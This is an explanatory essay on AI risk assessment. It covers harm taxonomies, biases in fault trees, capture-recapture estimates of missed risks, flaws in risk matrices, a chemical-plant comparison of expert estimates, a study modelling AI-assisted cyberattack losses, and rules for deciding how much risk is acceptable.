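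Once people have settled on a classification scheme, researchers can measure how consistently they apply it. Two members of Rowe's team independently compared the Reddit taxonomy with the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository and agreed on 21. They agreed in only about 72% of cases when judging whether the language model had put posts in the right categories. Rao and colleagues had another model sort the repository's risks into its seven broad domains, and it matched the human labels 83% of the time. Closer inspection showed that many of the mismatched risks could reasonably have gone in either domain. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. Sorting into given categories seems fairly consistent, but this doesn't show that other people would accept the categories.

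Khan and Prithula accept that any taxonomy of harm contains value judgements about what counts as harm and whose harm matters. They try to make theirs less arbitrary by checking it against eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism, rights-based ethics and the ethics of care. They read all eleven as condemning every category of harm, though for different reasons and with different force. This is some evidence that the categories do not reflect only one school's preferences. But the check involves interpretation. For example, they rate natural law theory as only indirectly opposed to psychological harm because its main concern is bodily integrity, and another philosopher might well disagree.

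### What existing lists leave out

The AI Risk Repository's other scheme sorts risks by their effects, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, the fullest covers 20, and the narrowest covers one. A company that used a typical framework as its checklist would therefore miss two-thirds of the subdomains found across the literature.

The fullest framework covers 20 of the 24 subdomains, but this score doesn't measure how many real harms it includes. Slattery and colleagues adjusted an existing taxonomy until it fit the risks they had collected, so a harm that no framework mentions has no subdomain and can't lower any framework's score. They also excluded non-English works and frameworks devoted to a single sector or kind of risk. The software company might find more about hiring in one of those specialised frameworks.

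Rao and colleagues compared the AI risks that developers and researchers list with harms that have occurred. They took the developers' lists from model cards, documents describing a model's uses and limits, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of 461,181 cards in July 2024, only 9,668 (about 2%) contained substantive information about risks. The researchers' list was an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository, with 967 risks. The harms came from 869 incidents recorded by January 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. The table gives each category's share of the entries from each source.

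| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap is large for developers on malicious use, which makes up 4% of what they mention, while fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of the incidents. The evidence that researchers overlook malicious use is weaker, because it makes up 17% of their entries, not far below its 22% share of incidents. A small share of entries also doesn't show that researchers missed a risk, since they can describe voice-cloning fraud in a single entry, while every fraud that reaches the news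 may add another incident. The developers' percentages are also hard to interpret because 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the percentages partly reflect which warnings people copy.

The Reddit taxonomy has different gaps. Of the repository's 24 subdomains, it fully covers 13 and partly covers 8, including cyberattacks but not weapons development, for instance. It misses three: the concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. Some posts discussed these subjects, but too few for the method to give them a category. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing, and people seldom experience the concentration of power as a specific event in their own lives. The method also favours common complaints, because it reduced the posts to about 43,000 concepts and built the taxonomy from the 20,000 most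 frequent. A rare harm could therefore be left out even if it was severe.

The Reddit posts do contain details that expert lists lack. Delivery drivers complain about opaque pay algorithms, and office workers about the extra work that badly planned AI projects create. Job seekers describe automated interviews that don't properly accommodate disabilities. The software company would benefit from reading these accounts before adding a video interview to its tool. Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so other people's complaints may be missing. But the analysis cost only about $3,500 in computing, so it is practical to repeat on other forums or on a company's own support messages.

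A longer list is not always more useful. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes the AI Risk Repository as a map that does not show how to measure any one risk, and treats this as a trade-off for being comprehensive. The software company could use the repository's 24 subdomains to check whether it has forgotten a whole area, such as privacy. It would still have to turn "unequal performance across groups" into a test with a sample, a metric and a threshold.

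### How people judge "everything else"

A 1978 experiment, reprinted in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), suggests that people give the wrong weight to a row for "everything else", which makes such a row more harmful. Participants looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how often each caused the failure.

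Students who saw the full diagram attributed about 39 of every 100 car failures to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined, and 8 to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without those three branches. Removing the branches does not make those failures less common, so this group should have attributed about 47 failures (39 + 8) to "all other problems". They attributed only 14, and assigned most of the failures from the removed branches to the branches still shown. Experienced garage mechanics did better, but they too attributed only about half as many failures to "all other problems" as they should have.

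In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate causes missing from a fault tree diagram. The first was availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the diagram does not bring the missing causes to mind. The second was ambiguity, since a person unsure where a cause belongs may assign it to a visible branch. The third was credibility, because people might assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. They found that availability broadly threatened the accuracy of these estimates and that ambiguity added to the problem where the categories were unclear, but that credibility explained none of the effect.

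When a company fills in its risk table, the assessors probably need to write down some examples of what "everything else" could contain before they estimate its probability, because the main problem is that unlisted causes do not come to mind. A warning that the list is incomplete might be enough if the problem were only that people trusted the diagram's author. Clear definitions of the other rows should help with ambiguity.

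Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. The way a list divides harms can therefore affect assessors' estimates. If the software company splits "unfair ranking" into "unfair to women" and "unfair to people with disabilities" but leaves "data breach" as one row, its assessors may give unfair ranking more weight without any new evidence.

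### Estimating how much is missing

The software company could estimate what its teams have missed from the overlap between their lists, as Potts and colleagues did for the warfarin service. Suppose one team finds 40 risks in the ranking tool and another finds 30, and 20 of these appear on both lists. The first team has then found 20 of the second team's 30 risks, or two-thirds. If it finds risks in general at the same rate, its 40 are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 60. The shortcut is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the overlap:

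40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 different risks (40 + 30 − 20) out of an estimated 60, so they have missed about 10. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the total could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 50 to 70 because of chance alone.

The method, known as capture-recapture, requires independent searches and equally findable risks. It also requires that the system did not change between the searches and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same risk. If one team wrote "misreads CVs with unusual layouts" and the other wrote "loses half the jobs in two-column CVs", these could count as one risk or two. If the person comparing the lists makes finer distinctions and counts only 15 matches, the estimated total becomes 80 (40 × 30 ÷ 15). The teams have then found 55 different risks and missed an estimated 25, up from 10, although nobody has looked at the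 tool again.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 40 risks that neither team could have found, perhaps because both consisted of engineers or both worked from a diagram that omitted the employer's rules. The true total is then 100, but the teams still have lists of 40 and 30 with 20 entries in common, so they calculate 60. Teams with different specialities can make the estimate too high. If one consists of lawyers and the other of engineers, they may share only 10 entries because each looked where the other did not, and the formula would give 120.

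Reddit users and legislators write for quite different reasons, yet they seem to neglect some of the same AI risks. According to the website of the MIT AI Risk Repository, the five subdomains that appear in the fewest documents in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, include all three that the Reddit taxonomy missed. The other two are risks from multiple AI systems and the devaluation of human work and culture. Anyone who treats lists from two such sources as independent will probably underestimate how much is missing.

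The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If it suggests that the teams have missed 80 risks, the company should keep looking, but if it suggests only five, the company should first check whether the teams had the same training and worked from the same documents. Ziosi and colleagues similarly caution that where their catalogue of unsolved problems in AI risk management lists few problems, it may be because nobody has studied the area well enough to identify more.

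### Completeness uncertainty in nuclear safety

Nuclear regulators have used incomplete lists for decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began teaching its staff and contractors to analyse system failures, and it later turned the course into a handbook on fault trees. According to the handbook, a fault tree includes only the causes of failure that the analyst considers most credible, not every possible cause. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis advised the commission that such trees could never be complete in a mathematical sense. The group thought analysts needed reasonable assurance that the omissions contributed little to the total risk.

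The commission's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, calls this problem "completeness uncertainty" and divides it into two kinds. Some contributors to risk are known but missing from the model, such as earthquakes in an analysis that covers only equipment failures. Analysts can add them, use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that they are too small to matter, or limit the decision to matters these contributors do not affect. Others are missing because nobody has thought of them, so analysts cannot reliably calculate how much risk they add. Besides considering the calculated risk, regulators therefore require several independent layers of protection, safety margins beyond what the analysis calls for, and monitoring of the plant in operation.

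This is a good reply to the objection that incompleteness makes listing harms pointless. An incomplete list can still show that one design is safer than another or that a particular hazard needs attention. It cannot establish that the total risk is low, and the nuclear approach does not rely on it for that without other safeguards.

The comparison has limits because a reactor's purpose and design change slowly, while the developer of a general-purpose model may change it several times a year and customers keep finding new uses for it. Lewis's standard of reasonable assurance that only small contributions are missing is much harder to meet for a changing system. But the software company can still adopt measures that work even if it has not listed the right hazard. It could ask recruiters to read 150 randomly chosen applications from the bottom of the rankings each year. If 2% of the applications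 in that group were there because of an unlisted fault, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The check would work whether the cause was a scanned CV, a career break or something nobody had considered, provided that the recruiter recognised a qualified applicant, but it would not detect a data leak.

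## Estimating how likely and how severe a harm is

Once a risk is on the list, the company that sells the ranking tool has to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Those estimates determine which faults it fixes first and, later, whether it may sell the tool. Skalt, Brinker and Pleil suspect that persuasion can matter more than fact at this stage. How far that is true depends on what form the estimates take, where they come from, and how much other competent assessors would disagree with them.

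### Words, scores and numbers

An assessor can give an estimate in words ("unlikely"), as a score (2 out of 5) or as a number (a 3% chance in a year). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lets developers use any of these. Ziosi and colleagues list its examples, which run from a single label such as "moderate" or "critical" to a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

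When assessors describe likelihood in words, someone has to decide what range each word covers. *ASSURANCE ASSessment of the Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Hourtolou, 2002) compares the vocabulary of seven European teams that had assessed the same chemical plant. One team used "improbable" for events it expected between once in 10 million years and once in a billion years. The French nuclear industry uses "unlikely accidents" for events expected between once in 100 years and once in 10,000 years. A reader who took the two labels to mean the same thing would misjudge the frequency by a factor of at least 1,000. Several of the teams had no fixed definitions and drew up new categories for each project.

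Numerical scores usually only rank harms, though they look more exact than that. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score treats both as measured amounts, and the result depends on where the assessor drew the boundaries between scores.

An estimate of likelihood depends on what the assessor counts. Suppose a fault makes the ranking tool misread one application in 10,000. The chance of a misreading is 0.01% for any one application, but the tool reads 10,000 applications a year, so the chance of at least one misreading in a year is about 63%. Both figures are correct, and a company that wanted to play down the risk would quote the first. The assessor also has to decide which past cases, if any, are similar enough to base the estimate on. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty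 and look more precise than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

Still, numbers have one clear advantage over words like "unlikely", which an audit can hardly refute. If the company predicts 100 wrongful rejections a year and an audit finds 400, everyone can see that the prediction was wrong.

### What a risk matrix can get wrong

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a score or colour that tells the company how urgently to act. The software company might use this one, which multiplies the rank of the probability band (1 to 3) by the rank of the severity band (1 to 3):

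| Chance in a year | Under 100 people wrongly rejected | 100 to 1,000 people | Over 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 to 10% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Under 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose one fault has a 9% chance of causing 900 wrongful rejections. It falls in the middle band for both probability and severity, so it scores 4. Another fault has an 11% chance of causing 101 wrongful rejections. It falls in the top band for probability and the middle band for severity, so it scores 6. The matrix therefore ranks the second fault higher, and the company fixes it first, even though its expected loss (the probability multiplied by the number of people) is about 11, compared with 81 for the first.

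The bands cause this error. An increase from 9% to 11% changes the score because it crosses a boundary, while an increase from 101 people to 900 doesn't because it stays within a band. Narrower bands make such errors smaller but can't remove them. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can give the same rating to risks of very different size. When the more frequent harms tend to be milder, as in the example, a matrix can rank risks worse than chance would. This pattern is common because people seldom leave harms that are both frequent and severe unaddressed for long.

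A matrix does get some comparisons right. In the one above, the expected loss is more than 100 people for every risk that scores 9, between 1 and 100 for every risk that scores 4, and below 1 for every risk that scores 1. Those three scores therefore rank risks in the correct order. Comparisons such as 3 against 4 or 4 against 6 can be wrong, because the possible losses overlap. A company could reasonably use a matrix to separate trivial risks from grave ones, and use the underlying figures to compare everything in between.

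Ranking harms by expected loss also involves a value judgement. It makes 100 certain rejections equal to a 1% chance of 10,000, though many people would consider the second worse because it could shut out a whole year's applicants at once. The Dutch rule for accidents at chemical plants reflects that view. The tolerated frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer, rather than the ten times that expected loss would require.

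### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Even a perfect formula depends on the figures put into it, and the best evidence of how far trained assessors disagree about those figures comes from the chemical industry. Between 1988 and 1990, 11 European teams each assessed the risks of the same installation and reached very different results. The organisers could not trace the differences to their sources in enough detail (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000, *ASSURANCE*). A second exercise, called ASSURANCE, therefore ran in stages from 1998 to 2001 so that its coordinators could compare the teams' work after each stage. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) gives the results.

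Seven teams assessed a real plant that stores ammonia, a toxic gas, for a fertiliser factory. The teams included research institutes, an Italian university, a consultancy and the British safety regulator. The plant had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten 100-tonne pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and loading and unloading areas for ships and trucks. All the teams visited the site, received the same documents and could question the staff.

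Each team first searched for hazards using its own methods. Their lists differed considerably in detail, but every team found the most important events. The teams then agreed on 11 accidents for all of them to analyse. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen. The French team instead counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before it could happen.

The teams' frequency estimates differed widely. Estimates for a break in the connection between a truck and the plant's unloading arm ranged from about one every 270 years to about one every 6.7 million years. Many of the reasons for the differences were mundane. One team analysed 10 metres of a certain pipe, while others analysed 800 or 900. One team assumed that this pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed that it was in constant use. Only some teams included valves and flanges. Teams took failure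 rates from different handbooks, or took different rates from the same handbook.

The coordinators then fixed some of these assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table shows how many times larger the highest estimate was than the lowest.

| Accident | First estimates | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe for refrigerated ammonia | 20,000 | 6 |
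| Break in a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Break between a ship and its unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Break between a truck and its unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes had come from teams answering different questions, and it shrank once they answered the same one. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the ratios fell to between 10 and 100 or so for every accident except the break at the truck, but their figures show three other accidents with ratios above 200. The ratio for the truck's tank grew because one team raised its estimate about 600-fold.

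The break at the truck shows why shared assumptions sometimes fail to help. One team had divided this accident into four causes: the arm could snap, the truck could move off too early, a flange could be defective, or someone could connect the flanges badly. Handbooks gave a failure rate only for the first cause, so the analysts guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of the total. Without that team's outlying estimate, the highest is 40 times the lowest. But the outlier may have come from the more thorough analysis, since drivers do sometimes pull away too early. The other teams' estimates could therefore be less accurate even though they are closer together.

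Estimates of severity varied too. If a ship's tank broke and spilled ammonia on the water, the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. In unfavourable weather, their estimates of the distance at which the gas would still kill 1% of people after half an hour ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The teams also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the plant's refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and released everything at once, some that the inner tank broke while the outer concrete wall held, and one that 40% of the roof gave way. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty.

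These differences would have affected decisions. Planners who keep housing away from chemical plants may draw a line where a permanent resident would have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in an accident at the plant. Averaged over all directions, that line was 125 metres from the plant in one team's analysis and 1,310 metres in another's, so the larger zone was about 110 times the area of the smaller. At the stricter level of one in a million, the distances varied less, from 820 to 1,676 metres.

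The teams agreed much more on how the accidents ranked than on the size of the risks. Four of the six teams that gave numbers ranked the break at the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent accident, and all six placed the rupture of a truck's tank at or near the bottom. All six also found that the plant, given the dense population the organisers had invented around it, exceeded the Dutch limit for accidents with many deaths. A company that only needs to know which fault to fix first can therefore tolerate much more uncertainty than one that has to show that a risk is below a fixed limit.

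Hourtolou, who took part for the French team, concludes that expert judgement was the most important cause of the variation. That is fair if "judgement" includes everything an analyst decides, but those decisions involved different kinds of problem. The analysts could have checked the length of a pipe by phone, and the organisers could have defined "catastrophic rupture". Only the question of how often drivers pull away too early left the analysts with much to argue about, because they had no data on it.

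Any margins of error the teams stated would probably have been too narrow to warn readers how uncertain the estimates were. Lauridsen and colleagues recall that in an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results.

AI assessors have shorter records of failure to draw on than chemical engineers do, and the systems they assess change faster. Unless AI assessors share definitions and assumptions, there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely than chemical engineers do.

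### Asking experts and combining their answers

When data are missing, a company can ask several experts and combine their answers. In a Delphi study, experts first give separate estimates, with reasons. They then see one another's answers, usually without names, and revise their estimates over one or more further rounds. Starting separately keeps a senior or talkative expert from setting the number for everyone. Revising lets experts correct misunderstandings, but they may also change their answers just to conform, so a narrower spread in the last round does not prove that the estimates have improved.

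Someone then has to combine the experts' final answers into one estimate. Suppose three experts put the chance that an update makes the ranking tool unfair to group B at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean, which adds the estimates and divides by three, is 3.7%. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root, is 1%. The first result is almost four times the second, although both use the same three answers.

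Each rule has a reasonable argument behind it. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks any of the three experts could be right and wants the 10% estimate to still influence the result. High estimates dominate this mean, which is prudent if they reflect knowledge the other experts lack but wasteful if they reflect a mistake. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks the experts are all estimating the same true value but missing it by large factors, some ten times too high and others ten times too low. However, very low estimates pull this mean down sharply, and a single estimate of zero makes the whole result zero.

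The choice of averaging rule would have mattered even more for the ammonia plant. The six revised estimates for the break at the truck have an arithmetic mean of about one accident in 2,800 years and a geometric mean of about one in 230,000 years. A company that chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore choose its result. It should fix the rule in advance, as Article 9 of the AI Act requires for test thresholds, and publish the individual estimates.

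The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who have shown that they estimate well. Besides the real questions, each expert answers test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each test question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true value about that often and are narrow enough to be informative. An expert whose narrow ranges often miss the true value may get no weight.

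Weighting judgements by performance on test questions, rather than by reputation, works only if skill on those questions carries over to the real ones. For the ranking tool, the organiser could ask about error rates in past audits of similar products. For an AI system that evades human control, there are few past cases to ask about, so the organiser has to judge whether success in forecasting, say, software failures is relevant.

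### Nine models of cyberattacks with AI

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts so far to quantify a risk from frontier AI. It estimates, for nine kinds of attack, how much more damage attackers would do with AI than without it.

The researchers began by choosing nine attacks, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. The attacks range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to elite state hackers stealing secrets. The researchers kept attacks that had been common in the past, that were realistic for the attacker, and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Because of the last criterion, readers can't infer from these nine attacks how often AI helps attackers in general.

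Next they calculated the expected yearly loss from every attack in the same way, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With invented figures, 100 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raised each factor by half, the total would be about five times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or $101 million. Modest disagreements about each factor can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the total.

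Murray and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, to divide each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step they included, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

They then estimated a baseline, which is the damage attackers would do if AI gave them no real help. They used police and industry figures and past cases, and one specialist reviewed each model. The data are poor because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often conceal attacks.

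Two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, connect the models to AI. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real security flaws for an AI system to find, exploit or repair. Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task. Neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people, although several of the attacks in the models depend on it.

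Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to make these estimates, and nine accepted. They worked on a single model in which a criminal group holds small companies' data to ransom. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. A full set covered ten factors at five levels of difficulty, or 50 answers per person, though the organisers dropped factors that were already near certain.

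For the other eight models, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the experts. It answered as five invented specialists with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a simulation combined the estimates. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. Because every expert was equally likely to be picked, the average result is the arithmetic mean of the experts' separate averages. This method therefore involves a choice of pooling rule too, and an expert with very high estimates strongly influences the total.

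In seven of the nine risk models, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage, most of all for fraudulent email sent by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still with a future AI system able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. In some attacks the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others mainly from a higher chance of success or greater harm to the victim.

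In the remaining two models, which cover ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Second, the simulated experts gave narrower and less skewed ranges than the baseline. Rare, very costly attacks pull an average up, so leaving them out of the range lowers the average even if nobody believes that attacks have become less harmful. At least part of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the method.

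In the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total damage that the humans expected could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. If the other eight models have the same gap, their results are lower than human experts would have estimated. Nobody can yet check the estimates against real attacks, so we don't know whether the human experts are right.

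The nine specialists also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should give a wide range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each specialist followed this pattern, where 1 is perfect, and the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. One specialist's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the specialist had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

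Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The models leave out any response from defenders and assume that attackers get full access to the AI system despite its safeguards. Their better argument for the work is that published numbers, unlike a rating of "high", let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, someone who doubts the result for small companies can look up the assumed number of criminal groups and propose another.

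### Harms that resist numbers

Murray and colleagues measured all harm in dollars for simplicity, but noted that cyberattacks can also cause psychological harm and even deaths. The software company would find it harder to justify measuring harm only in dollars, because the main harms from its tool are discrimination and lost dignity. Ziosi and colleagues observe that such harms are difficult to estimate clearly, even with words or scores.

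Part of the difficulty is that the number of people harmed may depend on how the company defines the harm. If the harm is a wrongly low rank, the company can estimate the number by checking a sample of applications. If the harm is the affront to dignity of being scored by software at all, the number is 10,000 a year. Once the company has settled on a definition, counting is often straightforward.

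Severity is harder to estimate than likelihood. A scale that describes each level is more practical than a monetary value such as the awards some courts make for injured feelings, which settle a dispute but do not measure the feeling. Level 1 might mean that a fault makes an applicant miss one interview but they can easily apply elsewhere, level 2 that it makes them miss interviews with many employers, and level 3 that it shuts them out of their occupation. Assessors can check their ratings against these descriptions. The company could have five people rate the same 20 cases separately and see how often they agree. Agreement would show that they understand the scale in the same way, but not that they are right to rate a given humiliation at level 3.

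Sometimes the company can avoid measuring the harm and ask how bad it would have to be to change the decision. Recall that the tool's equal setting wrongly ranks 180 people from group A and 120 from group B too low each year, and its low-error setting 100 and 160. Suppose an error counts for more when it hits someone from group B, because it adds to a disadvantage that the group already suffers. Let that error count as *w* errors against group A. The equal setting is better if

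180 + 120*w* < 100 + 160*w*

which holds when *w* is greater than 2. Nobody has to put a figure on discrimination. The managers need only decide whether a wrongly low rank for someone from group B is more than twice as bad, and people who would choose 3 and people who would choose 10 can agree on the equal setting.

The calculation still rests on a value judgement and assumes that harms add up person by person. Someone who thinks the gap between the groups is wrong in itself, however few people it affects, will object to adding the harms at all, not just to the value of *w*. The company should then report the gap separately and leave it out of any total. Managers will have to weigh several figures instead of one, but this keeps them from hiding a choice about equality in an average.

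Skalt, Brinker and Pleil are right that a bare "four out of five" for humiliation is no more precise than the words behind it. But the parties don't have to rely on rhetoric alone. They can check the number of people affected, the gap between groups and the point at which a decision changes, which leaves them less to argue about.

### Counting observable factors

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) proposes replacing intuitive scores with 64 factors that an assessor can observe. Some concern the impact of a harm, such as how sensitive the data are or how hard the harm would be to put right, and others concern its likelihood, such as how complex the model is or how often security incidents have happened. To estimate how likely the ranking tool is to discriminate, a company would ask whether anyone has tested it for bias, whether the use is new, and how diverse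 the applicants are.

A rule of thumb turns the answers into scores. Impact and likelihood each start at 1, and each relevant factor adds a point, up to 5. In their example, a system exposes sensitive data, and three impact factors apply: it has many users, the data are very sensitive, and the data are very valuable. The impact is therefore at least 4. A formula then combines the scores with a rating from 1 to 5 for how well the company's controls work:

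risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

An auditor can check the answer to a smaller question, such as whether a bias test took place, but not a feeling that discrimination is "unlikely". A fixed list of questions also helps a hurried team remember issues it would rather ignore.

But the assessor still has to decide when a factor applies. One assessor might say that the ranking tool affects many people because it ranks 10,000 a year, while another might compare it with a service that has 100 million users and say that it doesn't. Assessors can check a company's records for "historical bias incidents", but a company that has never looked for bias will have none on record, whether or not its tool is biased.

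The counting rule contains further choices. Every factor adds one point, so very sensitive data count for no more than a large number of users. Splitting "many users" into "many applicants" and "many employers" could have raised the same tool's score by a point. The French team at the ammonia plant had a similar problem when it counted the barriers between normal operation and an accident. Lauridsen and colleagues objected that the number of barriers is not informative enough unless someone also judges how good they are.

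The rating for how effective the controls are has the greatest influence on the final figure, but the formula lists no factors for setting it. For a tool with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, the risk is 8 if the provider rates its controls at 3. A rating of 4 reduces the risk to 4, and a rating of 5 reduces it to zero, although no control is perfect. A provider could therefore get a low score by rating its controls highly, without changing any of the 64 factors.

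Evidence from software security suggests that fixed questions alone don't make assessors' ratings consistent. Security teams rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer set questions, such as whether an attacker needs a user's help, and the system calculates a severity from 0 to 10. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users, who answered some of these questions inconsistently even for common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws a different severity rating from before.

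Murphy and Matthews accept that nobody can remove judgement entirely, and they allow assessors to depart from the rule of thumb where the context calls for it. The framework mostly moves judgement to the choice of factors, the decision about whether each one applies, and the rating of controls. That can still be an improvement, because people can dispute a written answer about one factor more easily than an overall impression. Murphy and Matthews have not yet tested the framework in practice. To test whether it makes assessments more consistent, a company could ask ten teams to assess the ranking tool, five using the 64 factors and five using an ordinary matrix, and compare how much the scores vary within each group.

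## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The company now has its estimates and must decide which risks it may accept. Say it has chosen the equal setting, which produces 300 wrongly low ranks a year, or 3% of each group. To decide whether 3% is acceptable, the company needs a rule, and someone has to choose that rule.

### Five rules for one tool

The simplest rule is to accept a risk if the estimate stays below a numerical limit set in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Developers of frontier AI instead mostly set limits on a model's capabilities.

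The software company could decide that the tool may wrongly rank at most 3.5% of either group low. The equal setting meets this limit, but the low-error setting doesn't, because it wrongly ranks 4% of group B low. If the limit applied to all applicants together, the low-error setting would meet it, because it wrongly ranks 2.6% of them low. The company therefore has to choose both the limit and the people it applies to.

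Koessler and colleagues find that regulators arrive at such numbers in three ways. They look at risks that people already accept, such as driving, copy other industries, or compare costs and benefits. Most seem to copy other industries. Many regulators limit one person's risk of death to one in a million a year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Part of that gap exists because the limits cover different activities, from tunnels to the transport of dangerous substances, but a factor of 100,000 is hard to explain unless regulators also disagree about how much safety is worth.

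Setting a risk limit in advance, like setting a test threshold in advance, keeps the company from choosing the limit to fit the results. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge.

Another rule is that the system must be no worse than existing practice. Suppose recruiters working without the tool wrongly pass over 350 people a year, 210 from group A and 140 from group B, or 3.5% of each. The equal setting improves on this for both groups. The low-error setting results in 90 fewer mistakes overall but 20 more in group B, so it is "no worse" only if a gain for group A can make up for a loss to group B. Under this rule, the recruiters' record also counts as good enough, even if they discriminate.

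Choosing a baseline is especially awkward for frontier AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that if each developer compares its model with a world in which rivals have released theirs, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They also want developers to state any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

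Under a cost-benefit rule, the company takes a safety measure only if the harm it prevents is worth more than the measure costs. A better CV reader would cost €60,000 a year and prevent 100 of the 300 errors. Paying specialists to label new training data every month would cost €400,000 and prevent another 50. If the company values each prevented error at €200, the benefits come to €20,000 and €10,000, so it takes neither measure. Anyone who puts the value above €600 would buy the better CV reader. A missed interview has no market price, so the company chooses the figure itself, and it saves money by choosing a low one.

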